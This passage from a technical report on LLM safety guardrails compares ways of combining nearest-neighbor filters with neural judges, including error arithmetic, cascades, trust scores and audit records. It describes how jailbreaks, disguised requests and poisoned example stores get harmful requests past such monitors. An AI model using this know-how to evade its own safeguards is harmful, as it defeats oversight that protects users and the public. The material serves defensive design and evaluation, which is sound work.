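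With little extra work, the operator can guarantee that some edits won't change the filter's answer. If the filter converts lookalike characters to ordinary ones and removes extra spaces before encoding, texts that differ only in those ways get identical representations. Several of the disguises that reduced Class-RAG's accuracy are of this kind.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of whether the verdict should change. Two added letters turn a question about legal fireworks into one about illegal fireworks, while PAIR can rewrite a whole request without changing its purpose. A guarantee that covered two edits would force the filter to give both fireworks questions the same verdict and still wouldn't stop PAIR.

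### Holes in the space of representations

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a region of harmful meaning directly in the space of representations, instead of counting edits, and checks whether a neural judge would block every point in the region. The check can be exact because the judge's last step is a function that only rises as its input rises. The paper applies this to three classifiers for toxic text, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box-shaped region it tested contained points that the classifier would let through.

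These holes do not prove that an attack exists, because there may be no text whose representation falls in one. A small margin in a nearest-neighbor filter does not prove it either, because edits to the text may never move the representation in the dangerous direction. A large margin does not prove safety without a limit on how far the encoder moves the representation when the text changes.

Most of the evidence on current text filters comes from attacks and altered inputs rather than proofs. For example, an optimized attack got 26 of 50 harmful requests past LADE, and Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on long inputs. A new attack could cause more errors than either of these did.

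### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The idea of using an input's nearest neighbors inside a network to detect alterations goes back to *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018). An altered picture usually resembles its true class in the network's early layers and the wrong class by the end. The method compares the neighbors at every layer, so such a change shows up as disagreement between layers.

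The method finds the 75 training pictures nearest to the input at each layer. For each possible label, it counts the neighbors at all layers that have a different label. It also counts the neighbors that disagree with the correct label of each of 750 or more pictures set aside for calibration. A label's score is the share of calibration pictures with at least as many disagreeing neighbors as the input has for that label. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility.

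Suppose the network has three layers, which gives 225 neighbors, and 12 of them have a label other than the best one. If 600 of 750 calibration pictures have 12 or more such neighbors, credibility is 0.80. If instead 90 neighbors have a different label and only 15 calibration pictures have 90 or more, credibility is 0.02, and the system should treat the prediction as unreliable.

This worked well on unfamiliar pictures. When a network trained on digits received letters, its own confidence averaged 33%, while the credibility score averaged 6%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The score also helped the researchers find wrong labels in two standard test sets by flagging pictures whose neighbors strongly supported a different label.

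Papernot and McDaniel's method raised accuracy on deliberately altered digits from 0.7% to 94.4% against one attack, but accuracy reached only 16.8% against another. They also tried an attack tailored to their method that makes a picture's first-layer representation resemble that of another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of photographed house numbers. They argue that the successful changes were large enough to make the pictures ambiguous to people as well.

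A credibility score is a statistical test that is reliable only when new inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, and an attacker chooses inputs that don't. *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin, 2019) reports an attack that cut the method's accuracy from 98.83% to zero. kNNGuard also combines neighbors from several layers, so its results on existing jailbreaks don't show how well it would withstand an attack aimed at those neighbors.

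## Combining a nearest-neighbor filter with a neural judge

Attackers who know how a filter works can usually get some requests past it, as they did with LADE. Running a nearest-neighbor filter alongside a neural judge helps if each catches the requests that the other misses. The benefit also depends on what the service does when the two disagree.

### Four ways to combine two verdicts

- Block if either objects. A harmful request gets through only if both miss it, but a false alarm from either one causes a refusal.
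- Block only if both object. False refusals become rare, but a miss by either one lets the request through.
- Let the filter settle close matches. If a request lies within a set distance of a stored example, the filter applies that example's label. The judge decides the rest.
- Send disagreements to a person. The service acts automatically only when both verdicts are the same.

Letting the filter decide close matches saves computation because the judge processes fewer requests. Most traffic is harmless, so nearly all of the saving comes from requests that the filter allows without sending them to the judge. If the filter can block close matches but not allow them, and the judge decides everything else, the result is the same as blocking every request that either one flags.

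### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The judge misses 10% of the harmful ones, so on its own it lets 100 through. The filter misses 30% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,990.

Under the "either objects" rule, the number of harmful requests that get through is:

judge's misses × share of those misses that the filter also misses

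If the filter and the judge miss requests independently, the filter misses 30% of the 100 harmful requests that the judge misses, so 30 get through. If the filter misses everything the judge misses, all 100 get through, and the filter has flagged 9,990 harmless requests without stopping any additional harmful ones.

How much a filter adds to a judge depends more on how many errors the two share than on the filter's overall miss rate. If the judge missed 100 harmful requests, a filter that missed 60% of all harmful requests but only 20% of those 100 would leave 20 undetected. A filter that missed only 30% of all harmful requests, but whose errors were independent of the judge's, would leave 30.

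To compare all four arrangements, suppose also that the judge wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and that all errors are independent. For the close-match arrangement, suppose 20% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones have a close match, and the filter misclassifies 2% of those harmful requests and 0.1% of those harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
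|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100 | 4,995 |
| Block if either objects | 30 | 14,935 |
| Block only if both object | 370 | 50 |
| Filter settles close matches | 84 | 3,397 |
| Person settles disagreements, never wrong | 30 | 50 |
| Person settles disagreements, wrong 10% of the time | 64 | 1,539 |

The figure of 84 depends on the judge missing 10% of what the filter passes on. If the judge would have caught all the closely matched attacks anyway, all 100 of its misses remain, and the filter's four errors raise the total to 104.

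Human review looks best in the table but requires someone to read about 15,200 requests, which takes 127 hours at 30 seconds each. Only 70 of the 10,010 requests flagged by the filter alone are harmful, compared with 270 of the 5,215 flagged by the judge alone. An operator could block every request the judge flags and have people review only those flagged by the filter alone. Reviewers would read 143 requests for every harmful one they found, and the monotony may lead them to start approving requests out of habit.

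Rejecting every request that either the filter or the judge flags also blocks three times as many harmless requests as using the judge alone. A fair test would lower the judge's threshold until it blocked just as many harmless requests by itself, then check whether the filter and judge together still caught more attacks.

### What a poisoned store can and cannot do

Under the "either objects" rule, a poisoned store cannot overturn the judge's block, because the service blocks any request the judge objects to, whatever the filter decides. An attacker who controls the whole store can make the filter approve everything, which brings back the judge's 100 misses, or flag everything, which makes the service block every request.

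The other arrangements lack this protection. If the service blocks a request only when both the filter and the judge flag it, a filter that approves everything lets all 1,000 harmful requests through. If the filter alone decides close matches, one safe example planted beside an attack lets that attack through without reaching the judge. With human review, the planted example turns a block into a disagreement between the filter and the judge, and the result depends on the reviewer. The attacker could also create so many disagreements that the reviewers fall behind.

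The guarantee holds only if the judge's verdict does not depend on the store. In Choi and colleagues' Membrane, the judge reads the stored cells before deciding, so tampering with them can affect the judge directly. Training the judge on the filter's verdicts creates the same dependence more slowly.

### Measuring the overlap

The most direct way to measure overlap is to collect harmful requests that the judge missed and count how many the filter also misses. This takes a large test set. If the filter misses 30 of 100 such requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 22% to 40%. If it misses 3 of 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If the judge misses 10% of harmful requests, collecting 100 misses takes about 1,000 harmful test requests.

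The two verdicts' agreement rate on ordinary traffic is a poor substitute. In the example with independent errors, the filter and the judge agree on 98.5% of requests, because both correctly allow nearly all the harmless ones.

The test should also report each kind of attack separately. Suppose half of 1,000 harmful requests are plainly worded, and the judge misses 2% of them and the filter 10%. The other half are disguised, and the judge misses 18% and the filter 50%. Errors are independent within each half, and the overall miss rates are still 10% and 30%. But 46 requests get past both, rather than the 30 predicted by multiplying the overall rates, because disguise makes requests harder for both to catch. If attackers disguised every request, 90 would get through.

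Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured overlap differently in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ranked jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similar the rankings are. This method requires no thresholds, but it covers every attempt, including those that both classifiers catch easily. Two classifiers could therefore have a low correlation because they rank the easy attacks differently, and still miss the same hard ones.

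### Why two filters may share blind spots

A filter that uses the judge's own activations relies on the same information as the judge. If a coded request produces activations like those of a harmless puzzle, it will lie near harmless examples in the store, and the filter and the judge may both miss it. The filter may still catch some requests that the judge misses, because the activations may contain signs of harm that the judge's final layers do not use.

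A filter that relies on the protected model is more likely to share that model's blind spots. For example, LADE misses some kinds of harmful requests that safety training did not cover, which are also the kinds the model is most likely to answer.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that such a filter can still complement a separate judge. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. They compared it with two external classifiers, separate language models fine-tuned to detect harmful exchanges. The larger external classifier's rankings were more similar to the smaller one's than to the probe's. With every version set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of user conversations, averaging the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers.

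The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same test set, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. The result may not hold for a nearest-neighbor filter. A probe learns which activations indicate harm, while an ordinary distance calculation also counts those that reflect subject, style or length.

The filter is more likely to catch requests the judge misses if the operator fills its store with the judge's confirmed misses. A store filled only with requests the judge blocked contains no examples of those misses.

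### Anthropic's classifier cascades

Layered filters have been tested, but not with a plain nearest-neighbor vote running beside a current judge. Lee and colleagues compared LADE with neural judges but did not combine it with one. Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the screening classifier used about a third as much compute as the main classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it for screening. Replacing the screening classifier with the linear probe made the compute for screening almost zero, because the probe reads activations that the protected model computes anyway. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic,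 so the average fell to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic says the finished system increases compute by only about 1%. LADE, which needs similarly little compute, could fill the same role.

The table compares four of Anthropic's systems and gives each one's cost relative to the first. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

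| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with small language model | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the vulnerability counts are too small to show that the probe made the cascade more secure. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none.

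A cascade that leaves the final decision to the second stage is a form of "block only if both object", because a request that the first stage passes never reaches the second. It can still work well if the first stage escalates readily, since escalating a request does not refuse it. If the filter in the million-request example flags 5% of harmless requests and misses only 2% of harmful ones, 20 harmful requests bypass the judge. With independent errors, the judge then misses 98 of the other 980. The cascade misses 118 harmful requests in total, compared with 100 for the judge alone, but the judge processes only about 51,000 requests instead of a million.

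### Averaging the scores

For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's final cascade averages the two scores instead of leaving the decision to the main classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 50% has a logit of 0 and 88% has a logit of about 2. If the classifier gives 2 and the probe gives −2, the final score is −0.2, or a probability of 45%. A service that blocks at 50% would allow the exchange, although the classifier alone would have blocked it.

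Giving a nearest-neighbor filter this much influence would be risky, because someone who tampers with the store could overturn the judge's verdict. A 13-to-0 vote for "safe" has a logit of minus infinity, which would outweigh any judge. The operator could cap the vote's logit, or use the average only when it is higher than the judge's own score, so that the filter could raise the risk score but never lower it. Averaging in a weak vote can also reduce accuracy without any tampering, as it did for kNNGuard on long inputs.

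### Tiered filtering with a single model

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested whether a second check reduces false refusals. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, in this case the probability that a text is harmful. It does not use nearest neighbors. The researchers put Jev in front of a small language model and compared a single threshold of 0.50 with a tiered system. The tiered system allowed prompts scoring below 0.30 and blocked those scoring 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, which Jev then checked.

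| Setup | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Single threshold of 0.50 | 17 | 27 |
| Tiers | 40 | 10 |
| Tiers without the answer check | 47 | 4 |
| Single threshold of 0.765 | 33 | 10 |
| Tiers with better thresholds | 28 | 10 |

The original tiers refused fewer harmless prompts than the single threshold of 0.50 but answered more harmful ones. They sent 79 of the 970 prompts, or 8.1%, to the second check. A single threshold of 0.765 gave the same number of false refusals as the tiers and answered fewer harmful prompts. Better thresholds put the tiers slightly ahead, but the researchers had chosen those thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the two designs did equally well, and the selected tiers never used the second check.

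The second check blocked 13 answers, and a researcher who read them found six safe. The check also missed some harmful requests because Jev received the answer without the question. "Where can I find people to shoot?" scored 0.78 as a prompt, but its answer scored 0.01, so the system released the answer.

A nearest-neighbor filter with a different encoder might add more than a second check by the same model would. It would still need to beat a judge whose threshold gives the same false refusal rate.

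### A stopgap while the judge is retrained

A nearest-neighbor filter can start blocking a newly reported attack long before anyone retrains the judge. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well defenses adapt after seeing a few examples of a new attack. For each kind of attack, a language model turned the observed examples into about 1,000 variations with different harmful goals. The models used in the study are long out of date.

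With one observed example per attack, fine-tuning a judge on variations of those examples cut successful attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and successful altered versions of them by 93.6%. The method closest to a nearest-neighbor filter, which showed the judge the five most similar stored attacks, was less effective. Peng and colleagues did not test a plain nearest-neighbor vote. The average attack success rate against the fine-tuned judge was 12% without the variations and about 1.3% with them. An operator could also store such variations in a nearest-neighbor filter, but the filter might then block more harmless requests.

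Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a recent fix to a neural judge. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model in response. Anthropic announced a retrained classifier 18 days later, on June 30. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

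An operator could add a reported attack and its variations to a nearest-neighbor filter on the first day, and block anything that either the filter or the judge flags. The filter might still miss reworded versions of the attack. Once the retrained judge caught the attack, the operator could delete those entries, which would end the false refusals they caused. Peng and colleagues warn that responding after an attack may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

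A filter can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic's classifiers do. If a nearest-neighbor filter did this, the 9,990 harmless requests in the example would get poorer answers instead of none. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic still says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what allow it to offer Fable to all users, so such repairs will probably continue.

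### Trust scores

A store can also help an operator decide which of the judge's verdicts to doubt. In 2018, Heinrich Jiang and colleagues proposed the trust score for this purpose, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. The method first removes stored examples in sparse regions, which may be outliers, then calculates:

trust score = distance to the nearest example with a different label ÷ distance to the nearest example with the judge's label

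In the worked example from the first section, the nearest unsafe example is at a distance of 0.10 and the nearest safe one is at 0.20. If the judge labels the input "unsafe", the trust score is 2. If it labels the input "safe", the score is 0.5, which means the nearest example contradicts the verdict.

In the paper's experiments, trust scores identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. Those classifiers predate modern language models, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. A request far from every example also tends to get a score near 1, which doesn't help determine whether to trust the judge's prediction.

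Trust scores could reduce human review by putting the most doubtful verdicts first. As with any other use of the store, an attacker can poison them. Planting a safe example near an attack raises the trust score when the judge wrongly labels that attack "safe". A low score can reasonably trigger a review, but a high one should not cancel a review the service would otherwise require.

### A record that a reviewer can check

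An auditor reviewing a decision needs to know what the filter and the judge each decided and how the service combined their verdicts. The table shows a possible record for the request in the worked example, under the "either objects" rule.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Encrypted copy and time received |
| Store version | Version 418 |
| Encoder version | Version 3, with fixed scaling values |
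| Filter's rule and settings | 5 neighbors, votes weighted by 1/*d*, block above 0.50 |
| Neighbors | Identifiers and labels of the 5 that voted and the next 3 |
| Distances | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, then the next 3 |
| Filter's verdict | Block, with a risk score of 0.69 |
| Judge's version and verdict | Version 12: allow, with a risk score of 0.12 |
| Final action | Blocked because the filter objected |

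The version numbers matter because the operator may have relabeled a neighbor or replaced the encoder since then. An auditor with saved copies of the labeled examples and the encoder can repeat the search and confirm the distances and the vote. The auditor can also use the three extra neighbors to test the effect of deletions.

The record should also show whether the filter found nothing wrong or did not run. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks. If the filter times out and the service records "no objection", an auditor cannot tell whether the store or the software failed.

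In a cascade, the judge never examines most requests, so its verdicts on them are missing from the record. An operator can fill in some of these verdicts by running the judge on a random sample of all traffic without acting on the results. This helps measure false alarms but finds few misses. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the judge misses 10% of those, a sample of 10,000 requests contains about one miss. Estimating how many attacks both the filter and the judge miss therefore requires a separate test set of known attacks.

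The operator can also use the records to check whether the filter is still worth running, by reviewing the requests that only the filter blocked and counting how many were harmful. If months of these blocks include no confirmed attacks, and customers keep winning appeals against them, the filter is adding refusals without catching anything the judge misses.
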